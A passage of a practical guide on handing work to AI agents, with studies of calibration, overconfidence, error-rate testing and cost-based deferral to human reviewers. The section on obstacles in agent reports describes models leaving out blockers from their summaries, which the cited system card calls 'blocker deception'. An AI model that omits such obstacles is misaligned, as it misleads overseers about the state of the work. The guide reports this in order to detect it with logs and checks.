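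Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and says commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such systems, but the Bun rewrite supports the claim. The models tested are no longer current, and newer ones probably do better, since scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% over 16 months of releases.

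An office can add its own check by having software count the transactions in a ledger and add up the amounts before and after each edit. This would catch a missing payment or a changed total, but not an expense in the wrong category.

### Asking the agent whether it will succeed

If agents knew which tasks they were going to fail, people would have much less work to check. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, February 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks that required changes to about four files on average. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before, during and after the work. It could read the code but not run the tests. In one version, it had to look for bugs in the finished work before giving its estimate.

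| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted three-quarters through | Predicted after | Predicted after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks but predicted a 77% success rate after seeing the finished work. The estimates made after the work also did little to separate good work from bad, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Estimates made before the work began had a slightly higher AUROC, between 0.53 and 0.64, although these differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the model's estimate and makes it give less weight to how hard the task is.

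Claude's estimates fell during the work about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so stopping it whenever its estimate dropped would have ended successful runs as well as failing ones.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs brought its predictions closer to the truth and sometimes exposed a real fault. In one task, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance of being right to a small patch that failed. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance. For GPT, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad patches equally, so subtracting a fixed amount would have worked as well. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further for failed patches than for good ones, but with only 100 tasks this could be chance. The bug search also more than doubled the cost of each review,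 from $0.23 to $0.52.

A company should therefore test an agent's predictions on whole tasks, even if the model is well calibrated on single questions. It can also train a separate predictor. Zhang and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the token probabilities from an agent's entire run. On a set of difficult science questions, the formula's AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.59 for the agent's stated confidence. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.03, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The formula's predictions closely matched the agent's overall failure rate but did little to separate wrong answers from right ones. The formula also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

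In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model to state at every step how likely it was to complete the task. The AUROC of these estimates rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85 across three simulated environments. Part of this gain came from a simple link between the length of an attempt and failure. In two of the three environments, the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted failure better than the trained confidence did. In another test, the model's confidence at the first step already identified the tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less reliable at separating good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Such a predictor is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to hand over than for deciding when to interrupt one.

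### Stopping to ask

Sometimes an agent is likely to fail because the request is incomplete. "Find me a shirt" leaves out the size and colour, and an agent that guesses them may do every later step correctly and still buy the wrong shirt. A single confidence figure can't show whether the task is difficult for the agent or the request is missing information.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested five models on shopping and household tasks, half of which left out necessary details. At every step, the model rated its confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request was, and it had to ask the user if the second rating reached 0.5. On the household tasks, this method scored 73% higher than a single confidence rating on a combined measure of asking when necessary and only when necessary.

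On incomplete shopping requests, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification 83% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 11%. Because models differ this much, each one needs its own test, which should include complete requests to catch unnecessary questions. The extra instructions slightly lowered average task success across all the tests, from 28.6% to 27.0%, and the agents remained overconfident about their actions.

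OpenAI says that the newer GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it makes sensible assumptions on minor points but waits for an answer on consequential ones. This is the company's own description, and the model may not treat the same decisions as consequential that the user would, so it is safer to list the decisions that always need a reply.

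### Obstacles missing from the agent's report

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a summary of what it did. Many users read only this summary, so they can miss whatever it leaves out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, so better conduct during a task doesn't guarantee a more complete report. OpenAI says added instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

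Suppose two agents each do 1,000 tasks and meet a serious obstacle in 100 of them. The first mentions 80 of the obstacles, so 920 of its reports describe no problem, and 20 of those (about 2%) are misleading. The second mentions only 50, so 950 of its reports describe no problem, and 50 of those (about 5%) are misleading. A manager who counted the problems mentioned would think the second agent's reports looked better.

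An agent's report on its work is one piece of evidence to compare with others. If an agent has to summarise 12 monthly accounts, the system's log shows which files it opened, and software can flag a summary based on only 11. The log has to come from the surrounding software, not from the agent. It also helps to require an entry for every item, with the result and where to find it, because a blank entry is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

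### Signs that a task can be handed over

A company might want an agent to merge duplicate records in its supplier database. The task is a good candidate for handing over if the company can check the result without trusting the agent, undo each step, and make the agent stop at set points.

When an agent merges duplicate supplier records, the number of invoices and the total owed should stay the same, and every bank account in the new records should also appear in the old ones. Software can check these things, but someone who knows the suppliers should review a sample of the merges, because software can't tell whether two suppliers with similar names are the same business. If the company can't say what a correct result looks like, it may have only the agent's fluent summary to judge by.

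**Reversible steps.** The agent should work on a copy, with a version saved after each stage. The order of steps also matters, because some information disappears once the work begins. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a task that required an agent to repair a spreadsheet formula and provide screenshots from before and after the repair. Claude Code made the repair before taking all the "before" screenshots, and scored 0.45. A system that kept a list of unmet requirements delayed the repair until it had taken those screenshots, and scored 0.87. This is a single example chosen by the system's developers, but a company can easily keep such a list.

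**Points at which the agent must stop.** Suppose the merge takes 100 steps, each with a 99% chance of being right. The company divides it into ten stages of ten steps, checks each stage, and allows one retry from the saved version if a stage fails. Each stage has a 90.4% chance of succeeding on the first attempt and a 99.1% chance within two. The whole merge then has a 91% chance of succeeding, compared with 37% for a single run without checks. This assumes that the checks catch every error and that the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

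The agent should also stop before any action the company can't undo, such as emailing or paying suppliers, and whenever it changes far more records than expected. The surrounding software should enforce these limits, because an agent might not follow a written instruction. For example, an agent that needs approval to pay suppliers should have no access to the payment system.

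## Measuring errors and confidence on your own cases

Published scores can narrow the choice of models, but they don't give the error rate on a particular company's refunds or referrals. To find that, the company has to run the model on its own past cases and count the mistakes. The same cases show whether the model's confidence helps find those mistakes.

### Choosing the cases

Most of the test cases should be drawn at random from recent work and include the same irrelevant material the model will face in use. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models questions about a set of invented financial documents. The models answered 82.9% to 89.4% correctly when given only the relevant documents, but 67.5% to 80.5% when given the whole set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell by nearly 18 points. A company that removes irrelevant files before testing will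 probably overestimate how well the model will do in use.

Past records can also reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four models to predict from a public registry whether 675 cancer trials would run to completion. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who had joined by then. A low number therefore suggests that the trial stopped early, but nobody could have had that clue in advance. A refund file might contain a similar clue, such as a customer's note thanking the company for the refund. The model should be given each case as it stood when the decision was due.

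The models also recognised many of the trials, giving the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them from the design alone. Their AUROC with patient numbers left out was 0.72 to 0.90 on the 675 trials, but 0.57 to 0.72 on 136 trials whose status became final in December 2025 or later. The newer trials may simply be harder to predict. Still, a company whose cases are public, as court rulings are, should test on cases too recent to be in the model's training data.

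People should settle the right answers before the model sees the cases, because a fluent answer can sway whoever is marking it. Ideally two people do this independently. Cases they disagree on should be kept in a separate group, since dropping them would make the work look easier than it is. The marking rule should be checked too. When Sánchez audited the program that marked the answers, several conclusions turned out to depend on that program, and two of the 41 questions were defective when checked against their own documents.

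### How many cases are enough?

If a model's true error rate is p, the chance that it makes no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 300 cases without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit, 1%.

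Suppose that only 15 of the 300 cases were dangerous, such as medical emergencies. With n = 15, the formula gives 18%. A model that misses 18% of emergencies still has a 5% chance of catching all 15.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Cases needed if the model makes no errors | Cases needed if it makes one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

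Few offices can label 3,000 cases, so a company that needs an error rate of one in a thousand will usually have to rely on checks that catch errors afterwards.

If 5% of a company's cases are dangerous, it would need to draw about 1,180 cases at random to get 59 dangerous ones. Searching the records for dangerous cases takes less work. The search should include complaints and near misses, because ordinary records may list only the dangers that someone noticed at the time.

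Dangerous cases need a separate error rate. Suppose the model gets six of 300 ordinary cases wrong (2%) and misses six of 60 dangerous ones (10%). Pooling them gives 3.3%, which describes neither group. In the company's real work, where 5% of cases are dangerous, the overall error rate would be 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%. That figure still hides the miss rate on dangerous cases, which could be as high as about 19% because the estimate comes from only 60 cases.

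Errors in opposite directions also need separate counts. For refunds, the company would count wrongful payments, wrongful refusals and replies its software couldn't use.

### Keeping some cases back

A company will usually adjust the prompt after seeing the first errors. The cases it used for this no longer give a fair error rate, because it chose the prompt to suit them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for approving agents that avoids this problem. The company chooses all the settings using one set of cases, freezes those settings, and tests the system on a second, unused set. The system passes only if the lower confidence limit on its reliability reaches the target.

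This requires a model to score above the target. If the target is 95% and the second set has 300 cases, a model that gets 288 right scores 96% but fails, because its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 93.6%. It needs to get at least 292 right.

A company that changes the prompt, or anything else, after seeing the test results needs new cases for the next test. Otherwise, it could keep retrying until an inadequate version passed by luck. If ten such versions each had a 5% chance of passing, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40%.

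Running 60 cases five times gives 300 answers, which help measure consistency but are still evidence about only 60 cases. Several cases from one customer may also be too alike to count as fully separate.

The company should repeat the test whenever the model version, the prompt or the search tool changes. It may not control when the model version changes. For example, Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Google's service answered with Gemini 3.6 Flash. Software should therefore record the version that the provider reports with each answer and raise an alarm when that version changes.

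### Asking, reading and sampling

**Asking the model** how confident it is adds only a few tokens and works with any model. In ConfidenceBench, a test of stated confidence, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options.

Models often give high confidence scores whatever the quality of the answer. In a chart-reading quiz, also by Sánchez, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% of the answers right and Gemini got 84.3%.

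**Token probabilities** take almost no extra computation to get, if the provider discloses them. But an answer's probability depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five small open models and recalculated each answer's probability after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The AUROC also rose, from 0.568 to 0.757. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 on the same answers, so which method looked better depended on the prompt.

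Token probabilities can also be extreme. Chen and colleagues report that in System1-Arena, Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 99.9% on 87% of the questions, although its overall accuracy was 73.9%.

**Sampling** several answers and counting how many agree gives a measure of confidence for any model, but ten answers cost about ten times as much as one. The measure is misleading when the model repeats the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which gpt-4.1 answered each of a set of graduate-level science questions 50 times. In 77% of the results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those.

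That model is old and the questions were hard, so the 48% won't apply to a current model on office work. In an exploratory comparison, smaller GPT and Claude models picked the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. If you check one company's model with another's, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

Combining two of the methods works better than using more computation on one of them. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues tested this on three open reasoning models in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026). The combined score is the average of two numbers: the share of answers that agree with the majority and the mean confidence stated with those answers. If two answers both say "refund", at 90% and 80%, the score is (1 + 0.85) ÷ 2 = 0.925. If the second answer instead says "deny" and a random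 tie-break picks "refund", the score is (0.5 + 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.7.

The table gives the average AUROC for each method.

| Subject | Stated confidence, one answer | Stated confidence, eight answers | Agreement, eight answers | Both, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Science, engineering and economics | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

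Combining both signals across two answers works better on average than using either signal alone across eight. Results vary widely by subject, though. With one answer, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.79 on business questions and 0.57 on law, which is little better than chance.

The best single method also varies. Stated confidence did slightly better than agreement here, but repeated sampling was far ahead on factual questions in the comparison by Matta and colleagues described earlier. A company with a few hundred labelled cases can calculate the AUROC of each method it can afford and use the one that scores highest.

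### Fifteen models against an honest guesser

ConfidenceBench, published in July 2026, has 200 multiple-choice questions, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues keep private. A quarter are about physical situations, a quarter are precise calculations, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest have practically unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times. The Brier scores range from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

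| | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 |
| Guesser who always states 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models got 55% to 69% of the questions right but still scored worse than the guesser, because confident mistakes hurt their scores more than their knowledge helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could have scored about 0.25 by stating 55% confidence every time.

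The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was nearly seven points less accurate but matched its Brier score and had a lower calibration error (0.069 against 0.086). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are a clearer example, because they were almost equally accurate but had very different Brier scores.

The human result comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, so it says little about people in general.

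### Does more reasoning make a model overconfident?

ConfidenceBench suggests that reasoning helps. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. The standard and high scores are too close to separate.

In System1-Arena, reasoning improved Qwen3.8-27B's answers but made its probabilities worse. With up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, while its mean confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4%. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 11 points to 22. Its Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 on that benchmark, worsened from 0.391 to 0.430.

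The most likely reason for the difference is how the researchers measured confidence. GPT-5 output a number, whereas Chen and colleagues used the probability of Qwen's answer token. A model's reasoning has usually settled on an answer before the model writes that token, so the token gets a high probability whether the answer is right or wrong.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found evidence for this in open models that read images. In one example, a model was measuring an object two inches long. As its reasoning moved towards "3 inches", the probability of that wrong answer rose higher than it was without reasoning. Across the tests, reasoning generally made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement among samples ranked them as well as before or better, probably because each sample starts its reasoning from scratch. Results were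 mixed when the models judged their own answers.

Longer reasoning can also make written judgements worse, so token probabilities can't be the whole explanation. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Longer reasoning made the models increasingly overconfident, while letting them search for evidence raised accuracy to 89.3%. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that overconfidence grew with deeper reasoning, especially on tasks where it did not improve accuracy.

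*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. Its experiments attributed the benefit to exploring alternatives and backtracking on earlier steps. One explanation that fits all these results is that reasoning improves confidence estimates when it gives the model a chance to find its own mistake, as in a calculation, and harms them when the extra text only builds a case for the first answer. Half of ConfidenceBench consists of calculations and physical puzzles, while System1-Arena includes forecasts and matters of opinion. The studies also used different models, so this explanation remains a guess.

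A company should measure a model's confidence at the reasoning setting the company will use. If the model reasons before answering, agreement among sampled answers is a safer starting point than the probability of the answer token.

### Correcting the numbers

A model can be badly overconfident and still rank its answers usefully. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open mathematical conjectures. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10%). It settled three of the eight it had rated at 80% to 89% and two of the 42 it had rated at 50% to 59%.

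**Recalibration** uses such results to replace the model's confidence figures with more realistic ones. The simplest method is to read "80% to 89%" as 38%, the share of those conjectures that the model settled. But the model settled three of eight, which is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%, so this method needs many cases at each confidence level.

With a few hundred cases, it is better to fit a smooth curve. A common choice, Platt scaling, first turns a probability p into its log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), and then calculates

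corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × log-odds + b))

Software fits a and b to cases with known outcomes. If a is 0.5 and b is 0, a stated 99% becomes 91%, 90% becomes 75%, and 50% stays 50%.

The correction needs testing on cases not used to fit it. Fezzi split the cancer trials in half, fitted the curve on each half and applied it to the other. The table shows the results with patient numbers left out. The Brier scores run from 0 to 1.

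| Model | Brier score, before → after | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.113 → 0.106 | 0.097 → 0.031 | 0.899 → 0.898 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.142 → 0.137 | 0.061 → 0.072 | 0.844 → 0.840 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.150 → 0.146 | 0.080 → 0.044 | 0.828 → 0.798 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.258 → 0.162 | 0.251 → 0.013 | 0.716 → 0.705 |

DeepSeek gained most from the correction because its raw forecasts were so extreme. It went from doing worse than 0.185, the score for predicting the average completion rate for every trial, to doing better. GPT-5.5 gained little, and its calibration error rose slightly.

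Recalibration did not improve any model's ranking of the trials. A single curve with a positive slope changes the confidence values but keeps their order, and the small drops in AUROC come from combining two halves that were corrected with different curves. If a model gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, recalibration can make that confidence more accurate but cannot help separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

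### New kinds of case

A correction based on how a model's confidence matched its accuracy on one set of cases may be wrong for other cases. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence on shoe refunds. The correction turns 90% into 80%. If the company starts selling electronics, and the model still states 90% on those refunds but is right only half the time, the correction will still give 80%.

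Wang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model extra training meant to improve its stated confidence, then tested it on two sets of mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. A correction fitted to the easier set would have left the model far too confident on the harder one.

A model can be overconfident on some kinds of questions and underconfident on others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on ConfidenceBench's physical puzzles and word questions, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. A single correction that lowered all its confidence figures would have made those for the unknowable questions less accurate.

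A company with enough cases can fit a separate correction for each main type of case. It should refit them after any change to the model, the reasoning setting or the prompt, since a new prompt alone can change token probabilities substantially. When a new kind of case appears, people should decide the first few dozen themselves while the model answers the same cases. Until they have compared the results, the company has no basis for trusting the model's confidence on the new cases, even if the correction works well on the old ones.

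## Setting the point at which the model hands over to a person

Once a model's confidence figures match how often it is right, a company can choose the confidence below which a person takes the case. This is called **deferral**. The surrounding software decides whether to defer after the model has answered. *GLiDE* (2026) distinguishes this from abstention, in which the model itself picks an "I don't know" option. A system can use both.

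### A rule from three costs

Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve or refuse claims. A wrong decision costs E dollars, a review by a person costs R dollars, and reviewers get a share h of claims wrong. If the model's chance of error on a claim is p, the average costs are

letting the model decide: p × E

handing over: R + h × E

Handing over is cheaper when p × E is greater than R + h × E. Dividing by E gives the rule:

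hand over when p > R/E + h

If a wrong decision costs $2,000 (E), a person's review costs $20 (R) and the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time (h), the limit on the model's chance of error is R/E + h = 1% + 2% = 3%. The model should therefore decide only when it is more than 97% confident. At 95% confidence, a claim costs $100 on average if the model decides and $60 if a person does. At 99%, the average cost falls to $20 if the model decides and stays at $60 if a person does.

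| Change to the example | R/E + h | Model decides above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 97% |
| An error costs $200 | 12% | 88% |
| An error costs $20,000 | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| A review costs $5 | 2.25% | 97.75% |
| A review costs $100 | 7% | 93% |
| Reviewers make no errors | 1% | 99% |
| Reviewers get 10% wrong | 11% | 89% |

The limit on the model's chance of error never falls below h, the reviewer's chance of error, however expensive an error is, because handing a case to someone more likely to get it wrong does harm. An insurer that assumes its reviewers are perfect will set the confidence cutoff at 99%. It will then pay $20 to review each claim at 98% confidence, although its reviewers are no more accurate than the model on those claims.

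If even the model's most confident answers are wrong more than 3% of the time, every claim goes to a person and there is no point in using the model. At the other extreme, when there are two options and the confidence is calibrated, no review is worth its cost once R/E + h reaches 50%, because the answer the model picks is wrong at most half the time. With $20 reviews (R) and 2% reviewer error (h), that happens when the cost of an error (E) is less than about $42.

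One kind of error often does more harm than its opposite, as in triage, so each answer may need its own cutoff. If wrongly refusing a claim costs $500, and reviewers' mistakes on those claims cost the same, the highest acceptable chance of error for refusals is 4% + 2% = 6%. The model could then refuse a claim when its confidence is above 94%, but approve one only when its confidence is above 97%.

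The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derived the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject doubtful cases. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two options and a single rejection cost. This version matches the rule above when h is zero and gives the same thresholds as the earlier arithmetic for factual questions. With a cutoff of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%, so a company should check its model's calibration most carefully near the cutoff.

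### Reading an error-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself. An error-coverage curve shows how the error rate on those cases changes as coverage grows. The curve is made by sorting cases with known answers by the model's confidence, highest first, and calculating, at each point in the list, the share of the model's answers so far that are wrong.

The right end of the curve is the error rate when the model decides every case. If confidence is informative, the curve starts near zero and rises to the right. A flat curve means handing over the least confident cases works no better than handing over random ones. A curve that is high at the left end means the model is often wrong when it is most confident.

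Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, measured such curves for three small Chinese decision models on about 305,000 "hard" decisions, those with a single correct label. Leaving out the least confident 20% of decisions raised accuracy from 83.1–86.0% to 92.5–94.7%. The table shows the largest model's results. The last column, calculated from the published accuracies, gives the error rate among only the cases added since the row above.

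| Coverage | Error rate, all cases decided | Error rate, cases just added |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 90% | 9.3% | 41.4% |
| 100% | 14.0% | 56.7% |

The last column is the one to compare with R/E + h. The model is wrong on 13.4% of the cases added between 50% and 80% coverage, far above the insurer's limit of 3%, even though its overall error rate at 80% coverage is only 5.3%. For the insurer, 100 cases would cost about $3,400 if the model decided 50 of them, about $9,600 if it decided 80, and $6,000 if people decided them all.

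The curve depends heavily on the kind of case. For the largest model, its average height was 1.1% in medicine, which accounted for about two-thirds of these decisions, and 7.6% in law. Yan and Guo advise using labelled data from the application itself to set the cutoff.

Two models with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. Chatrath and colleagues had 16 agents audit patient records and assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right. Without review, GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate and Claude Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate. To reach an overall reliability of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to refer 39.2% of cases and Sonnet only 29.6%. Sonnet's confidence scores were better at separating its wrong answers from its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence levels, and the procedure for choosing a cutoff found none that worked for it except referring every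 case. No agent could have exceeded 90% reliability at any cutoff, because the reviewers were assumed to get 10% of referred cases wrong.

### Certified deferral

A cutoff that looks good on past cases may do worse on new ones. When Chatrath and colleagues chose cutoffs that just met the target on one set of cases, only 46% of the cutoffs passed a statistical test on a second set. With a safety margin of five percentage points, 95% passed.

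**Certified deferral** replaces the guessed margin with a statistical guarantee. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) starts with 200 questions whose answers are known and a maximum acceptable error rate. The procedure counts the answers at or above each confidence level the model used, counts the errors among them, and uses these counts to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. It then picks the lowest cutoff whose upper limit is no higher than the acceptable maximum. If no cutoff qualifies, the model hands over every question.

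With many cutoffs to choose from, a bad one could pass by luck, so each must pass a stricter test. Suppose there are 20 possible cutoffs, and all 120 answers above one of them are right. If this were the only cutoff, the insurer could be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2.5%. To keep the same overall confidence with 20 cutoffs, the procedure divides the 5% risk of a wrong guarantee by 20, which raises the limit to

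1 − 0.0025^(1/120) = 4.9%

Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 3% would take 197 answers above the cutoff, all correct. A company that sets its cutoff in advance, based on its costs, would need fewer because it tests only one cutoff instead of several.

Shen tried the procedure on 11 small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. With a maximum error rate of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations received a cutoff, and with 10%, none did. So few received one partly because there were only 200 questions. The models are also old, and their stated confidence was a poor guide to their errors.

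The guarantee assumes that new cases come independently from the same source as the 200. When Shen applied cutoffs chosen on school science questions to questions about common misconceptions, all five models tested exceeded the 20% maximum, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate across the cases the model decides, so the rate for one group of claims can be much higher.

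Conformal prediction, a common technique, gives a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one in, say, 90% of all cases. This guarantee does not limit the error rate among the cases the model decides alone. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested models on changed kinds of input, and rules based on such sets exceeded a 10% error limit in a third to a half of the tests.

### Learning which cases to hand over

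The cost rule uses one error rate for all reviews, but reviewers are better at some cases than others. **Learning to defer** means training a separate component to assign each case to the model or to a person. If reviews cost nothing and all errors are equally bad, the best assignment gives each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that the component that decides when to hand over makes the fewest possible errors only if it can identify exactly the cases in which the person is more likely to be right than the model. It doesn't need the correct answers to do this, but detecting when the model is uncertain is not enough, because the person may be no better on those cases. The more specialised the person's expertise, the more finely the component has to distinguish between cases.

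When the person relies on information the system doesn't have, even the best component will generally assign some cases wrongly. Suppose the insurer's model is right on 80% of repair claims. A reviewer recognises the garage in half of the claims, and is right on 95% of those but only 55% of the rest. If the file doesn't show which garages the reviewer knows, the component can use only the reviewer's average accuracy of 75%, so it leaves every claim to the model. Assigning the claims from familiar garages to the reviewer would have raised overall accuracy to 87.5%. The insurer could recover some of that gain by recording which garages each reviewer knows, or by letting reviewers take claims from the model's list.

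Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* that an agent should ask for help when help is likely to improve the result, not whenever it is unsure. If nobody can predict next month's price, handing the forecast to a person takes up their time without making the forecast better.

### Confident errors that never reach review

A cutoff can't catch a mistake the model makes with high confidence. In *LoMASA*, Liu and Du (2026) simulated a sales assistant that handled 1,512 decisions about price quotes. Fixed rules sent 42.5% of them to a manager, the salesperson got the 19.5% on which the models were unsure, and the system settled the other 38.0% itself. Of the 49 risky cases the rules did not cover, the system sent 11 to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, but missed 15. It also sent the manager 90 cases unnecessarily.

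The cases people already review contain none of these errors, so people can detect the failure by checking a random sample of the decisions the model made alone. Suppose the insurer checks 100 of 10,000 such decisions and finds three errors. The best estimate is 300 errors in total, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 850. Kiyani and colleagues build such checks into their method by sending a small random share of confident cases for help.

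*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses another measure, the share of the model's errors made at 90% confidence or more. If that share is high, raising the cutoff a little won't help, and the company needs a different kind of check. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, 38% to 53% of the confident errors were faulty calculations from the right figures. Ordinary software could catch many of those by redoing the calculations.

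### A second model that repeats the first one's mistakes

To save reviewers' time, a company may first send doubtful cases to a second model. Finding these cases is often easier than correcting them. In *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of classifying opinions in text, the least confident 10% of predictions in one dataset were wrong 42% of the time, compared with 13% overall. As *Signed Rescue Routing* (2026) points out, the second model helps only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

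Handing over more cases can lower accuracy. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), a small specialised model was right 92.7% of the time and the larger Gemma 4 31B 87.5%. Passing the least confident 10% of cases to Gemma raised the combined accuracy to 93.4%, but passing on half of all cases lowered it to 87.7%. Accuracy would also fall if the model handed its confident cases to human reviewers who are less accurate on them.

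Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested Jev and three inexpensive language models on grading texts against set criteria. Passing Jev's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even with cutoffs chosen in hindsight. A second model would also be a poor check on confident decisions, because the language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, while independent mistakes would have matched about half the time. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels.

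Asking many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

A second model may add little if it rarely changes the first one's answer. When Liu and Du had their larger model redo 53 decisions that the smaller one had made alone, it made the same choice every time. Before paying for a second model, a company can test it on 100 labelled cases from the doubtful group and count how many of the first model's errors it corrects and how many right answers it changes to wrong ones.

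### A changed mix of cases

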